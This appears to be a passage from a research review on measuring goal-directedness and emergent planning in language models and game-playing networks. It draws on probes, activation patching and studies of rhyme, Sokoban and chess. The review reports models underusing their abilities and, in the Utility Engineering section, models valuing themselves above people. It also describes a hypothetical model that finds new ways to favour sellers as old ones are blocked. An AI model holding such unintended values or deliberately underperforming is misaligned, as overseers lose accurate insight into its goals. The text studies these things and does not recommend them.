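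"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score must be at least as high for that state as for the outcome. A planner that aims at next week's deliveries must therefore also appear to aim at some state tomorrow. Observers can test for that without waiting a week, but they can't tell from MEG whether the planner pursues tomorrow's state for its own sake.

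MEG's main weakness is that it describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it. On ordinary mornings, all three planners in the table could get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

### Separating effort from ability

If a delivery van reaches the right depot 80% of the time, its planner may be performing as well as a faulty screen allows, or it may be able to check the location but not do so. MEG gives both planners the same score. The measure from Everitt and colleagues distinguishes them by comparing a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow. Suppose the planner can phone the depots, and locates the parcels 95% of the time when that is its only task. If it sends the van to the right depot 80% of the time during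 normal work, and guessing would succeed 50% of the time, its score is (80 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.67. If 80% were the best it could do, its score would be 1.

Besides the tower task with noisy measurements, the researchers used three others. In one, models chose how to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible, so success depended on how many arrangements they considered. In another, they also had to build the towers, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and 20% of their updates included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to all of this. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

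Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop.

Scores on this measure differed from plain task success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores. Models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. This order also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that the measure reflects a fairly general trait, at least among tasks with blocks.

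A low score could still have more than one cause. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing the experimenter's goal weakly, or it might be strongly pursuing another aim its developers trained into it, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly. The calculation also assumes that a small task requires less motivation than a large one, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Looking inside GPT-OSS-20B

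These four tests don't look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined both a model's behaviour and what was happening inside its network. The researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal on square grids with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells per side, ranging from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

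The model chose optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Walls had a larger effect, as 100% of its moves were optimal on open floors but only 66.6% were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on a fixed direction, whereas the agent in CoinRun was.

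When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect it learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Other researchers have used probes on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. In this study, the best probes correctly identified about 70% of cells. The maps were blurred, but the best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

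On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so the model may have made some of its mistakes because it was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of where things were. This evidence is limited because the decoded map predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%), and because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance.

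Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activity recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activity from before. But the activity from before reasoning held more information about longer plans. The probe used it to predict the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

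A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers tried activation patching, in which they copied in activity from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once did change it, but that replaces so much of the activity that it is almost like showing the model the other grid. The researchers therefore found the kind of information a goal-seeking system would need, but didn't show which part of that information drives the model's choice. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also argues for intervention tests, to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one.

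### Are goals only in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections uses an odd case, a maze with no cheese. Every strategy there is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random seems to be pursuing it optimally. This doesn't refute MEG, which gives such a mouse a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote. But it shows that a score of zero can't rule out a goal, since a mouse may search eagerly for cheese that isn't there.

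Their point about the precision of goals is more successful. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can separate some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for another food, but they can never test every finer distinction. A finding about a system's goal is therefore only as precise as the alternatives the experiment could distinguish. This also limits Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence, which apply only once someone has specified the outcome.

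They also object that methods built for one agent fail when two mice watch and react to each other, because the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical problem for MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues already expect to be hard to compute in large environments. It is less of a problem in principle, because Kenton and colleagues' framework covers several agents, although it assumes they all play optimally. An experimenter can also sometimes hold one agent's behaviour fixed while testing the other.

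Rajcic and Søgaard argue against probes on the grounds that different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. That classifier did no better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt that one probe could detect a given goal in every network, but it has little bearing on the GPT-OSS-20B study, whose probes read the activity of a single model. Raw weights are also especially hard to compare, because reordering a network's units changes the order of its weights but not what it computes.

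A goal can lie partly outside the system that pursues it. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow and know nothing else about cheese. A perfect reading of its brain would reveal only "yellow", and an observer would have to look at the maze to see that the yellow thing is cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard base their main argument on Dennett's intentional stance, on which several descriptions of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that a score shows only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. But two observers who choose the same variables and the same goal will calculate the same MEG for the van, and how they describe the van doesn't affect whether it takes the other road after the roadworks. The objection succeeds against a single score that holds for every goal and environment, but not against predictions about what a system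 will do when particular things change. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

### Comparing two ways of training

To learn whether one kind of training produces more goal-directed systems than another, researchers need to hold ability constant. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that has a different history. Researchers could similarly train two copies of one network differently until they perform equally well, then test both in the same scaffold.

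MEG is a poor choice for this comparison if researchers apply it only to the task they used to match the systems. If one system is better trained, it will usually score higher because it makes fewer mistakes, and two systems that make the same choices must get the same score. MEG is useful when researchers measure both systems in new situations, or measure them against outcomes that nobody asked them to pursue.

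Everitt and colleagues' measure corrects for ability directly, so it can compare systems that are imperfectly matched in ability. However, it requires both systems to understand an instruction. A network fresh from pretraining may continue the text of the task instead of doing the task, and its low score would then be weak evidence of how strongly it pursues outcomes.

Researchers can compare two systems most clearly by changing the value of an outcome, or which action leads to it, and checking that both systems have registered the change. Suppose two planners, trained differently, both correctly report where each road leads after roadworks 95% of the time. If one then takes the new road on 90% of mornings and the other on 40%, they differ in how they use that information, probably because of the difference in training. Probes could help explain such a gap, but researchers would have to train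 separate probes for each network, and a probe might do worse on one network only because that network stores the same information in a form that is harder to read.

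## Can training on prediction alone produce planning and goals?

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict text, so it has never received a reward for achieving anything. If base models still pursued outcomes of their own, developers could not keep a capable system a tool just by avoiding reinforcement learning. Experiments so far show that training on prediction can produce planning over words and phrases, but they provide much weaker evidence that it produces goals beyond the text.

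### What next-word prediction rewards

For each word in a document, pretraining reduces the quantity

loss = −log p(next word | all earlier words in the document)

During pretraining, the earlier words given to the network always come from the document, even where the network would have written something else. Unlike a recommender system, it therefore can't influence its own later inputs, which is why Butlin thought that pretraining could not teach instrumental behaviour.

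During next-word training, a failure to plan can hurt a network's predictions on only one word. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a network that expects "a" instead of "an" does badly on that word, but training then supplies "an" anyway, and the network can go on to predict "accountant". When the network generates its own text, a wrong "a" stays in the sentence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) cites an earlier suggestion that supplying the correct words in this way reduces the pressure to plan. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its training method, which makes a model work several steps ahead internally before it chooses a word, beat standard next-word training on planning tasks such as Sudoku.

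But the same sentence shows why prediction can reward looking ahead. Suppose the next noun is "accountant" with probability 0.7, "bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "treasurer" with 0.1. The best probability for "an" is then 0.7, and the model can work that out only by anticipating the noun. Training rewards this anticipation immediately, at the word "an", so no later reward is needed. When the model generates its own text, expecting "accountant" can lead it to write "an" first.

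Text also records the behaviour of people who want things. In a series of emails about the price of a car, a network can better predict the next email if it represents the writer's goal of paying less, at least as a fact about the writer. If someone then uses the network to continue the emails, the text it produces will tend to serve that goal.

### Goals that belong to characters

The pseudonymous writer janus called such networks simulators, comparing them to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a person walking to a shop and a rock rolling down a hill. The laws have no goal, even though the person does. In the same way, one network can continue a detective's words, a murderer's words or a table of rainfall figures, and any goal belongs to the character it is writing. A comment on *LLMs Cannot Usefully Be Moral Patients* quotes janus looking for a word for something that role-plays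 "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

Chatbots are a harder case because developers train them to play one character most of the time. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how its author used to believe that ChatGPT had learned to pursue helpfulness itself instead of being a simulator. Alternatively, ChatGPT may still be a simulator that human raters have rewarded for playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour as long as the assistant is the only character anyone sees.

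To tell them apart, an experimenter could look for a goal that persists when the character changes. For example, a model could write the buyer's side in 100 negotiations and the seller's side in another 100. Its lean toward higher prices would be

lean = (average price as buyer + average price as seller) / 2 − average price in similar human text

Suppose the human average price is 100. If the model gets 90 as buyer and 110 as seller, the lean is zero and each character is pursuing its own interest. If it gets 95 and 115, the lean is 5, so something is raising prices in both roles. That could still be a flaw in how the model imitates people. To test this, the experimenter could fix the price and see whether the model finds another way to enrich sellers, through characters who have no reason to help them. If it did, and kept finding new ways as the experimenter blocked the old ones, that would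 be hard to explain on the simulator view.

The two-role test by Migliarini and colleagues is close to this design. Many models argued for whichever side they were given, as the simulator view would predict. But those models had all been through later training, and the test covered only one kind of decision.

Another test is whether a model reproduces a character's mistakes. If a model that can play chess well only predicts, it should still play badly when it continues a game between beginners, whereas a model with the goal of winning would play its best whoever it was imitating. Playing too well wouldn't prove that the model had that goal, though, since it might just be poor at imitating beginners.

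Imitation could still give a model a lasting goal if all the examples it learned from shared one. The people who appear in web text have conflicting goals, so a network predicts the text better if it can switch between them. A network trained only on records of drivers delivering parcels would get no practice at switching. It might learn to get parcels delivered in any situation, or it might just copy the drivers' usual detours. Closing a road that was never closed in the records would help show which it had learned. Fine-tuning on the answers of a single helpful assistant is more like training on the drivers' records than like pretraining on web text.

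### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming poetry is a good test of planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense. A model could write most of the line and then look for a word that fits, or it could choose the word first and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of the work.

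Researchers gave the model a first line about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced "rabbit", they built a more readable approximation of the network that divides its activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to be active for one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

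They then changed these features in the original network. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The middle of the line changed too, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, the model wrote a line that ended in "green". For this couplet, the change worked only if they made it at the line break.

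Lindsey and colleagues added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem that began with moonlight, the second line had originally been about a peaceful night but now ended with a meadow's "verdant green". So the model can build a sensible line around a word it is given in advance, but the 70% doesn't measure how often it chooses such a word by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and they couldn't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method had missed it. They say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

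Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a different method, which translates a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The paper also shows a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". But both models had received further training after pretraining.

### Planning in some models and not in others

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later word and passed a second test. Suppressing the feature early had to remove that later word and also change both the next word and something in between. No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word,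 so the model had apparently improvised.

The same model did plan ahead when writing some computer programs. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which the programming language numbers as 1. It wrote a comma partly because it was planning to write that "1" later in the line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. They examined 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version could solve and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

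The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It also planned, but sometimes toward the wrong word. In one formula, it planned toward both a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and it got the formula right once the researchers suppressed the minus sign. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The sample is small, and the tuned version was guaranteed a perfect score because the researchers chose tasks it could solve. But finding plans in the base version is direct evidence that training on prediction can produce them.

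Planning also depends on model size. Hanna and Ameisen tested tuned Qwen-3 models on sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the models' mistakes. Base versions were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing "an" but worse at choosing "is" before "1" in sentences that required arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the arithmetic result to the emphasis on mathematics in tuning.

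Researchers disagree about how much models plan whole lines of verse. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions. They averaged each network's activity at the end of lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the network's activity at the end of a new first line. Most models then switched to the target rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed.

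Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though it was not told to rhyme. The researchers call implicit planning universal, and found more of it in larger models and in tuned ones.

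Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in Qwen-3. When they changed the rhyme features, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed too. But those words did not help the models reach the rhyme. With the features still changed, a model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme from its original half-finished line as from the line with the new words.

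Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a possible reason for such disagreements. In larger models from three families, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. A model that can look back at "grab it" at the end of the second line doesn't need to have chosen "rabbit" earlier.

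This also affects how to interpret Maar and colleagues' results. Most of their models responded strongly only when they altered activity at the last word of the first line. That could change the sound the model later attends to without changing any plan. Their deletion test is better evidence of planning because it leaves the model no earlier sound to attend to. Still, a model could score above chance on that test while doing little to prepare the endings of many lines.

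| Study | Models | Training after pretraining | Where it found planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | About half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Base and tuned versions | Some programs, but not the couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Mostly tuned, with base versions for comparison | Simple grammar, rarely whole couplets |
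| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Base and tuned versions | All models, more weakly in small ones |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Not stated | At the line break in one model |

None of these studies found a general planner. Maar and colleagues report that rhyming and answering questions depend on different parts of the network. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in the training text, because planning is hard to learn and models first learn simpler ways to reduce the loss. The open models are small by current standards, so the absence of a general planner in them is weak evidence about the largest models.

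### Planning a sentence and planning to affect the world

In all these experiments, the planned outcome is a word in the model's own text. Writing "an" so that "accountant" can follow is instrumental behaviour in a very weak sense, and it works equally well if nobody reads the sentence. To plan an effect on the world, a model would have to predict what a reader will do and choose its words accordingly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two candidate rhymes look a little like options being considered, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model compared the consequences of each.

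A base model continuing a letter that asks for a refund might write politely because such letters are usually polite, or because it predicts that politeness will get the refund. If we add to the prompt that this company pays only customers who threaten to leave, and the model then writes a threat, it is probably using a prediction about how the company will respond. But it could still be writing this way only because the customer in the letter wants a refund. To test this, an experimenter could have the model write the company's reply and see whether it still favours a refund. Pretraining data contains many letters and replies from which a model can learn such predictions, but the loss is the same whether or not the customer in the text gets the money.

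### Do consistent preferences amount to goals?

A different line of research asks models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, swapping the order to reduce its influence. They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that

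P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

matched the answers as closely as possible. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has a utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. One kind of contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The survey *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) mentions a separate study in which smaller and older models also had less consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that AIs have already developed value systems, including some values that no developer wanted, such as valuing themselves above people.

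Consistent choices alone don't establish that conclusion. A program that always picks the city with more inhabitants never makes circular choices, but it doesn't want cities to grow. Under the simulator view, better models may be more consistent because they play the same character more steadily from one question to the next. Researchers could test this by repeating the questions with different characters and checking how much of the ranking stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues describe the models they tested as assistants, so their results also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

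Models' answers can be inconsistent when the questions ask for amounts. If a mug is worth $10 to someone and a lamp is worth $25, that person should pay $15 to exchange the mug for the lamp. A model that answers $8 can still rank the lamp above the mug every time. Ford, Bahk and colleagues ran checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. However, they asked models to estimate what a person would pay, so their result is stronger evidence against treating such numbers as precise than against models having values.

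A goal should also affect what a model does to bring about the outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven tuned models. They first replicated the consistent rankings, which correctly predicted 94% of choices not used to fit them. They then had the models write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

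The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but the test makes it hard to treat a model's ranking of outcomes as a motive. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise reports that preferences estimated from models' choices between uncertain outcomes describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do.

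Zhou and Ackerman did find that some outcomes mattered. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred that entry to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models against them, so the effect may well come from that later training rather than from prediction.

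## Can reinforcement learning produce planning that nobody programmed?

In reinforcement learning (RL), unlike in next-word training, an early action can make a later reward possible or impossible, so a network that looks ahead may get more reward. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan through RL, although nobody programmed it to search through possible moves. Researchers have read its plans, changed them and worked out much of how it makes them.

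### Planning without a world model

Engineers have usually built planning into game-playing systems by hand. They supply a model of the environment, which predicts the result of each action, and write a search procedure that uses the model to try out sequences of moves. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches with the known rules of the game. Its successor MuZero learns its own model, but engineers still wrote its search procedure.

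Many definitions of planning required a system to consult an explicit model, so they excluded model-free RL, which uses neither a model nor a search procedure.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) questioned this in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* by asking whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly was itself planning. They preferred to judge planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with a huge variety of situations, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when it has more time to think.

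Sokoban suits this kind of test. The player moves around an 8 × 8 grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and one careless move can make the level impossible. The player gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

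Suppose a level takes 30 steps to solve and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 3%. At the start, the 10-point bonus for finishing is worth about 4 points (10 × 0.97³⁰). Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns 1 point almost immediately, but if that box blocks the corridor to the other targets, the player can never earn the bonus. A player that looks only one or two steps ahead will push the box there anyway.

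Guez and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next. It stores a set of numbers for every square of the board, and each layer updates a square's numbers using those of its neighbours. The network repeats this computation several times before each move, in repetitions called ticks. A version with three layers and three ticks performs nine rounds of computation per move.

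After a billion training steps, this version solved 99% of levels it had not been trained on. Three networks designed to mirror planning algorithms solved 56% to 84%. When the researchers made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on harder levels rose by about 5%, but waiting did not help a simpler recurrent network.

This suggests planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also work better with more computation. Researchers had to look inside the network to settle the question.

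### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. After 250 million steps of training, their network with three layers and three ticks solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

They guessed that the network would store its plan as two concepts for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will push a box off the square. Each takes the value "up", "down", "left" or "right", or "never" if the agent won't do so again during the level. For example, if a box has to travel two squares right and then one down, the second concept should be "right" for the first two squares on its path, "down" for the third, and "never" for squares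 the agent won't push a box off.

The researchers looked for these values by training probes on the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a single square. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it was very unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. The probes predicted both concepts far better than similar probes trained only on the board. They improved very little when they were also given the numbers for neighbouring squares, so the network apparently stores its plan for each square at that square.

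The network's plan is more like a map covered in arrows than a list of coming actions such as "left, left, up". The researchers also tested for such a list, using probes that had 64 times as many weights and could read a whole layer, but these did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board.

The researchers could watch the arrows appear over successive ticks. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. If a box is 12 squares from its target and a path grows by one square per tick, working from both ends cuts the time needed to build the path from 12 ticks (four moves) to six (two moves).

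The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the problem. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level, the network found a way round it. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the network revises its plans. In a broader test, the agent had to stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, and the plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

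### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues also edited the plans to test whether the network uses them. A probe learns a pattern of activity for each value, such as "never" or "down", and the researchers added that pattern to the network's activity at chosen squares.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

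| Layer edited | Agent redirected: probe's pattern | Agent redirected: random pattern | Box redirected: probe's pattern | Box redirected: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between random patterns, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. But the probes' patterns worked better in every layer, and the agent's stored plan changed along with its behaviour.

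Editing the network could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target made the level impossible to solve. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved the vast majority when it was made to wait first. Writing part of the right plan into the network also let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. This is strong evidence that the network uses these plans, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to help.

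The network's plans became readable at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from waiting. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and copies whose plans were easier to read also gained more from five steps of waiting. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the edits.

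### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network with the same design. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward.

These circles apparently give the network time to finish its plan. Most began in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during circles than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

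Circling is a simple case of instrumental behaviour, since it slightly reduces reward now but helps the network avoid a fatal mistake later. Nobody rewarded it directly. Training could have strengthened a habit of circling whenever the plan was incomplete, so the network may not represent its own need for more time.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the strict sense, which would mean generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no sign that it assigned values to whole plans.

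### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number at a square generally means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%.

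The network starts a path by activating a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, then spread this activity from square to square. Some extend a path forward from a box, and others backward from a target. A separate set of kernels lets a path turn, but its weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

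Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the extension kernels spread these too. A negative number at a dead end travels back along the path and erases it, a form of backtracking that leaves room for an alternative. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppressed each other, both paths stayed active.

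The researchers tested their understanding by changing the network's weights. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and its long paths tended to fade on a much larger board. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 stabilised these paths enough for the network to solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately. They couldn't interpret 21 of the original network's channels.

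The extension kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. A network trained with a "model-free" method can therefore still learn a model, because the term means only that nobody gave the network a model or a procedure for using one.

This mechanism also weakens the earlier doubt about search. The network can hold two possible paths at once, rule out moves that would fail, and act on whichever path wins the competition between them. This is planning, but it is crude because the path channels don't represent how long a path is. A shorter path usually wins only because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

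### Looking ahead in chess

Evidence of look-ahead also comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a programmed search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues turned off the search and studied the network alone. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move in a puzzle is the first player's second turn.

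The researchers used activation patching, replacing the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. The square where a piece would land on the third move was unusually important for choosing the first. In one layer, patching it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to only 37%. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

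Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

But this network learned by supervised training on the output of programmed searches run by an earlier version of the engine, not by model-free RL. Its look-ahead is therefore evidence that a network can learn to plan by copying a planner's choices. It doesn't show that reward alone can produce planning in chess.

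Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that even when this look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. They studied 8,648 puzzles in which the network favoured the correct move in an intermediate layer but finally chose another. The correct move often sacrificed a piece, and the network usually chose a quieter one instead. The moves that would have followed the correct one were still present in the network's activity and still affected the output.

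The last layers apparently override the look-ahead with a preference for safe play. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective didn't cause the problem, because the search that produced the training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Safe play probably helps in ordinary games but does harm in unusual ones. Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

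### Which conditions mattered?

Several features of the Sokoban experiments might have encouraged planning, including the recurrent network, irreversible moves, variety of levels and delay before the largest reward. Nobody has removed these one at a time while checking for internal plans, but Bush and colleagues' additional networks allow some comparisons.

A network can learn to plan without repeating its computation before each move. A network with nine layers that ran once per move (one tick) had readable plans that influenced its actions, and it solved 94.2% of unseen levels after 100 million training steps. A network with one layer and nine ticks also planned, but solved only 84.9%.

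Recurrence doesn't seem to be necessary either. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet, which carries nothing over from one step to the next. Its plans became more accurate from block to block, and the routes for boxes formed before the agent's own movements. Editing the plan in the first block very reliably redirected both the boxes and the agent. The researchers call these results preliminary, but the findings suggest that a deep enough network can plan over successive layers, as a recurrent network does over successive ticks.

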